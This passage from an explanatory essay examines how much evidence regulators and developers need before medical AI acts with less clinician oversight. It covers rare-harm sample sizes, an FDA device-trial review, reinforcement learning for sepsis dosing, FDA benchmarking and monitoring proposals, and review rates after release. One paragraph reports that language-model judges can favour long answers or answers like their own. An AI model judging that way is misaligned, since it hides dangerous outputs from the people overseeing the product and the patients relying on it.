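The hardest part is checking the notes. A surgical team usually sees a severed artery, but a wrong allergy in a note may harm a patient at another hospital two years later. Reviewing 300,000 notes for two minutes each would take 10,000 hours and would reveal errors but not their consequences. If follow-up found only half of the serious harms, the developer would need 600,000 notes with no known harm, rather than 300,000, to support the same claim.

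Estimating each part of the harm formula separately may not reduce the number of notes a developer needs. A few thousand notes are enough to measure an error rate of 2%, and developers can measure the catch rate by planting errors. But showing that no more than 1 in 1,000 uncaught errors does serious harm requires following about 3,000 uncaught errors. If 1% of notes contain one, that again takes 300,000 notes. Experts can instead rate how dangerous each error looks, as the physicians in the Davis pilot did. This takes far less work but replaces observed harm with opinion.

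Requiring a perfect record can also reject a robot that is safe enough. A robot that seriously harms 1 patient in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 operations without a serious harm. A fairer trial that allowed some harms would need about 20,000 operations to give this robot an 80% chance of passing. Proving that a robot is safer than surgeons is harder still. If surgeons seriously harm 1 patient in 500 and the robot 1 in 1,000, a conventional randomised trial would need roughly 23,500 operations in each group.

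These numbers apply to one product in one fairly uniform use. Doctronic's agreement with Utah covers 192 drugs, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each would take 576,000 clean renewals. Grouping similar drugs would reduce that number but would require assuming that their risks are alike. A software update can also make the earlier cases less relevant.

### What researchers have tested so far

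Few devices have evidence of this kind. In a review in PLOS Digital Health, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start, and 12 of the 1,357 had posted results. Three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

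The review relied on one American trial registry and one index of medical papers, so it could have missed trials in other registries or under other product names. But even if it found only a tenth of the outcome studies, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the devices. Not every device needs such a study. Software that measures lung volume could reasonably reach the market on evidence that its measurements are accurate, but that evidence is not enough when a hospital wants to act on the output without a doctor.

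Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small groups of similar patients, and they often excluded vulnerable people. These limitations matter most for the step to level 4, which depends on performance across the whole operating domain. Lunde attributes them partly to weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and clearance based on similarity to existing devices. Other countries often rely on FDA clearance, so a product with little testing may reach patients quite unlike those in its studies.

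### Systems that learn how to treat

Evidence is hardest to collect for a system that learns a treatment strategy, such as the AI Clinician for sepsis. Most diagnostic software learns from labelled examples, and its developers can check each answer against a label. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on the patient's current state. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) built it to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours and rewarded it when patients survived.

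Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so the developers have no agreed set of correct treatments to test a policy against. Comparing the policy with what doctors did would not prove whether it is good or bad.

A program can't learn to treat sepsis by experimenting on patients the way it can learn a video game by trying millions of bad moves, with everything it needs to know on the screen. Festor and colleagues note that no simulator imitates patients well enough to replace them, and that hospital records omit some of what determines how a patient will respond.

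The remaining option is to learn from past treatment, but records show only what happened after the doses doctors gave. If doctors made the same choice as the program in half of the four-hour steps, only about 1 patient in 1,000 would have received exactly the recommended treatment over ten steps. A database of 17,000 patients would contain about 17 such patients, and they may have been unusually well or ill. Researchers can use the other records only by making assumptions about what would have happened under different doses.

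The results also arrive late. A vasopressor can raise blood pressure within minutes, but damage to the kidneys may take days to appear, and a patient may die weeks after the decision that led to the death. Developers have to choose which of these results to reward the program for. Rewarding blood pressure gives quick feedback but may favour doses that harm the kidneys. Rewarding survival avoids that problem but makes it hard to tell which of many doses helped.

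A randomised trial could avoid much of this uncertainty. If 30% of patients would normally die, and the program's advice reduced that to 28%, a trial would need about 16,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the trial would support only level 1, because doctors could have ignored the program's worst suggestions. Festor and colleagues were preparing the AI Clinician for clinical evaluation in 2021, and their safety argument varied with the intended level of autonomy and with how ready the hospital was to use the program.

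### Matching tests to a language model's job

Developers of medical language models often report high scores on exam questions. Ye and colleagues consider such tests useful mainly for models that explain medicine or summarise records (L0 and L1, the two lowest of their four levels). A model can pass a licensing exam and still give bad advice about whether a particular patient needs an MRI.

Their survey matches tests to what a model is allowed to do. At L0, the tests should cover accuracy, completeness and readability. At L1, evaluators should check whether the model has left out or invented anything, and whether its sources support each claim. Scores based on shared wording are poor at catching these errors, since a summary that turns "no history of diabetes" into "history of diabetes" keeps almost all the right words.

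L2 models give advice about individual patients, so their confidence has to match their accuracy. HealthBench, for example, scores a model's replies in realistic conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. At L3, where a model prepares orders for approval, evaluators also have to test whether it uses other software safely and leaves an auditable record. Problems from the lower levels carry over, so an order drafted perfectly from a false allergy record is still dangerous.

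The survey covers only assistive systems, so it describes in detail what to test before a model advises or prepares work, but gives much less detail on what to test before the clinician stops checking its output.

### Examining software like a doctor

The same difficulty led the FDA to consider a "competency-based approach" in its August 2026 discussion paper, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Examiners can't test a medical student on every possible patient, so they sample the student's knowledge, watch the student at work and keep checking after the student qualifies. Generative AI is similarly hard to test because users can ask it anything and it can answer the same question in many ways. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency cites two studies that called such software "too broad, adaptive,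 and opaque" for existing device rules.

The process would begin with benchmarking, which means running the finished product on many test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the agency would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. Several correspond to increases in autonomy. One measures how quickly a system calls for help as a patient's condition changes, and another checks whether it indicates when it is uncertain. Others repeat questions in different words and compare results across accents, ages and other groups, which is relevant to performance across the operating domain. For agents, the tests would also check whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

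Benchmarking can't show how a product will work in a clinic, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table is a judgement about the methods' limits.

| Method | What happens | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes information from past patients | How patients would have answered its follow-up questions |
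| Shadow deployment | The product runs during real care, but its output is hidden from staff and does not affect treatment | Whether clinicians would catch its errors |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the product | Illnesses and behaviour that actors can't reproduce |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases | Errors that the clinicians also overlook |
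| Prospective study | Researchers follow its use with patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Harms too rare for the size of the study |

Shadow deployment can be more informative about autonomous software than about assistive software. If a program is meant to clear X-rays without a radiologist, its hidden results show fairly directly which ones it would have cleared. But hidden results can't show what a radiologist would have done with a program's advice. The method works less well for treatment, where each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision.

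According to Covington, the FDA could scale the evidence to the risk, so not every product would need a prospective study. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds the five methods reasonable and familiar from other devices, but sees difficulty in choosing the number of cases and the pass mark. The FDA asks for advice on the number of cases.

For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a consensus of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A product that matched the median clinician would clearly help patients who have no doctor, but patients whose doctors are better than the median would be worse off relying on it instead.

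The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants evaluation of defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. The FDA's elements are already fairly specific, so part of this dispute is about wording. But the Chamber's objection has merit, because people who pass a medical exam have usually learned a great deal that the exam didn't cover, and examiners can't assume the same of software.

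The number of test cases also depends on who marks them. According to Innolitics, the FDA would accept a language model as the judge if the model were independent and qualified, which could make it affordable to mark tens of thousands of answers. Ye and colleagues warn that such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own, and recommend that people check them regularly. If a judge missed half of the dangerous answers, the product's measured rate of dangerous answers would be half the true rate.

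### Proof before release or monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and look for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics argues for this trade because a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, since it earns its living by helping companies get devices cleared and proposed a similar trade to the FDA in 2024. The arithmetic of rare harms still supports part of its argument, because few developers could follow 300,000 uses before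 launch. The American Hospital Association also told the FDA in an earlier consultation that some risks of adaptive AI may emerge only after deployment, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the uncertainty while evidence is gathered. The consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA at its earlier hearings on generative AI that the risk of harm would grow substantially without stricter oversight than is currently required. It also wanted developers to disclose how often a product is likely to produce false content. Monitoring also has a technical weakness, because repeated benchmarks and output samples measure what the software produces, not what happens to patients afterwards.

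Commenters have also disagreed about whether the FDA needs new rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient before and after release, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the endoscope maker Olympus asked the FDA to monitor AI through manufacturers' existing quality systems. Lenz sees a gap in that approach, because those rules require new checks after release when a manufacturer changes the design, but generative AI's performance may drift without any deliberate change. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and adds that the FDA has suggested this kind of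 trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

How many people the trade puts at risk depends heavily on how much of the output someone reviews. Suppose a product seriously harms one patient in every 1,000 uses, and reviewers recognise every dangerous output they see. They need to review about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they review everything, about three patients will have come to serious harm by then. If they review 1%, the product will have been used 300,000 times and harmed about 300. The rate of harm cancels out:

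expected harms before reviewers are likely to see one ≈ 3 ÷ share of uses reviewed

The trade is therefore easier to defend if a product starts with few patients and full review, and if its mistakes are reversible. An acne cream could meet those conditions sooner than a heart drug. Doctronic's agreement with Utah eventually reduces review to 5% to 10% of renewals for every drug on the list. At those rates, it would take 30 to 60 serious harms before reviewers had probably seen one.
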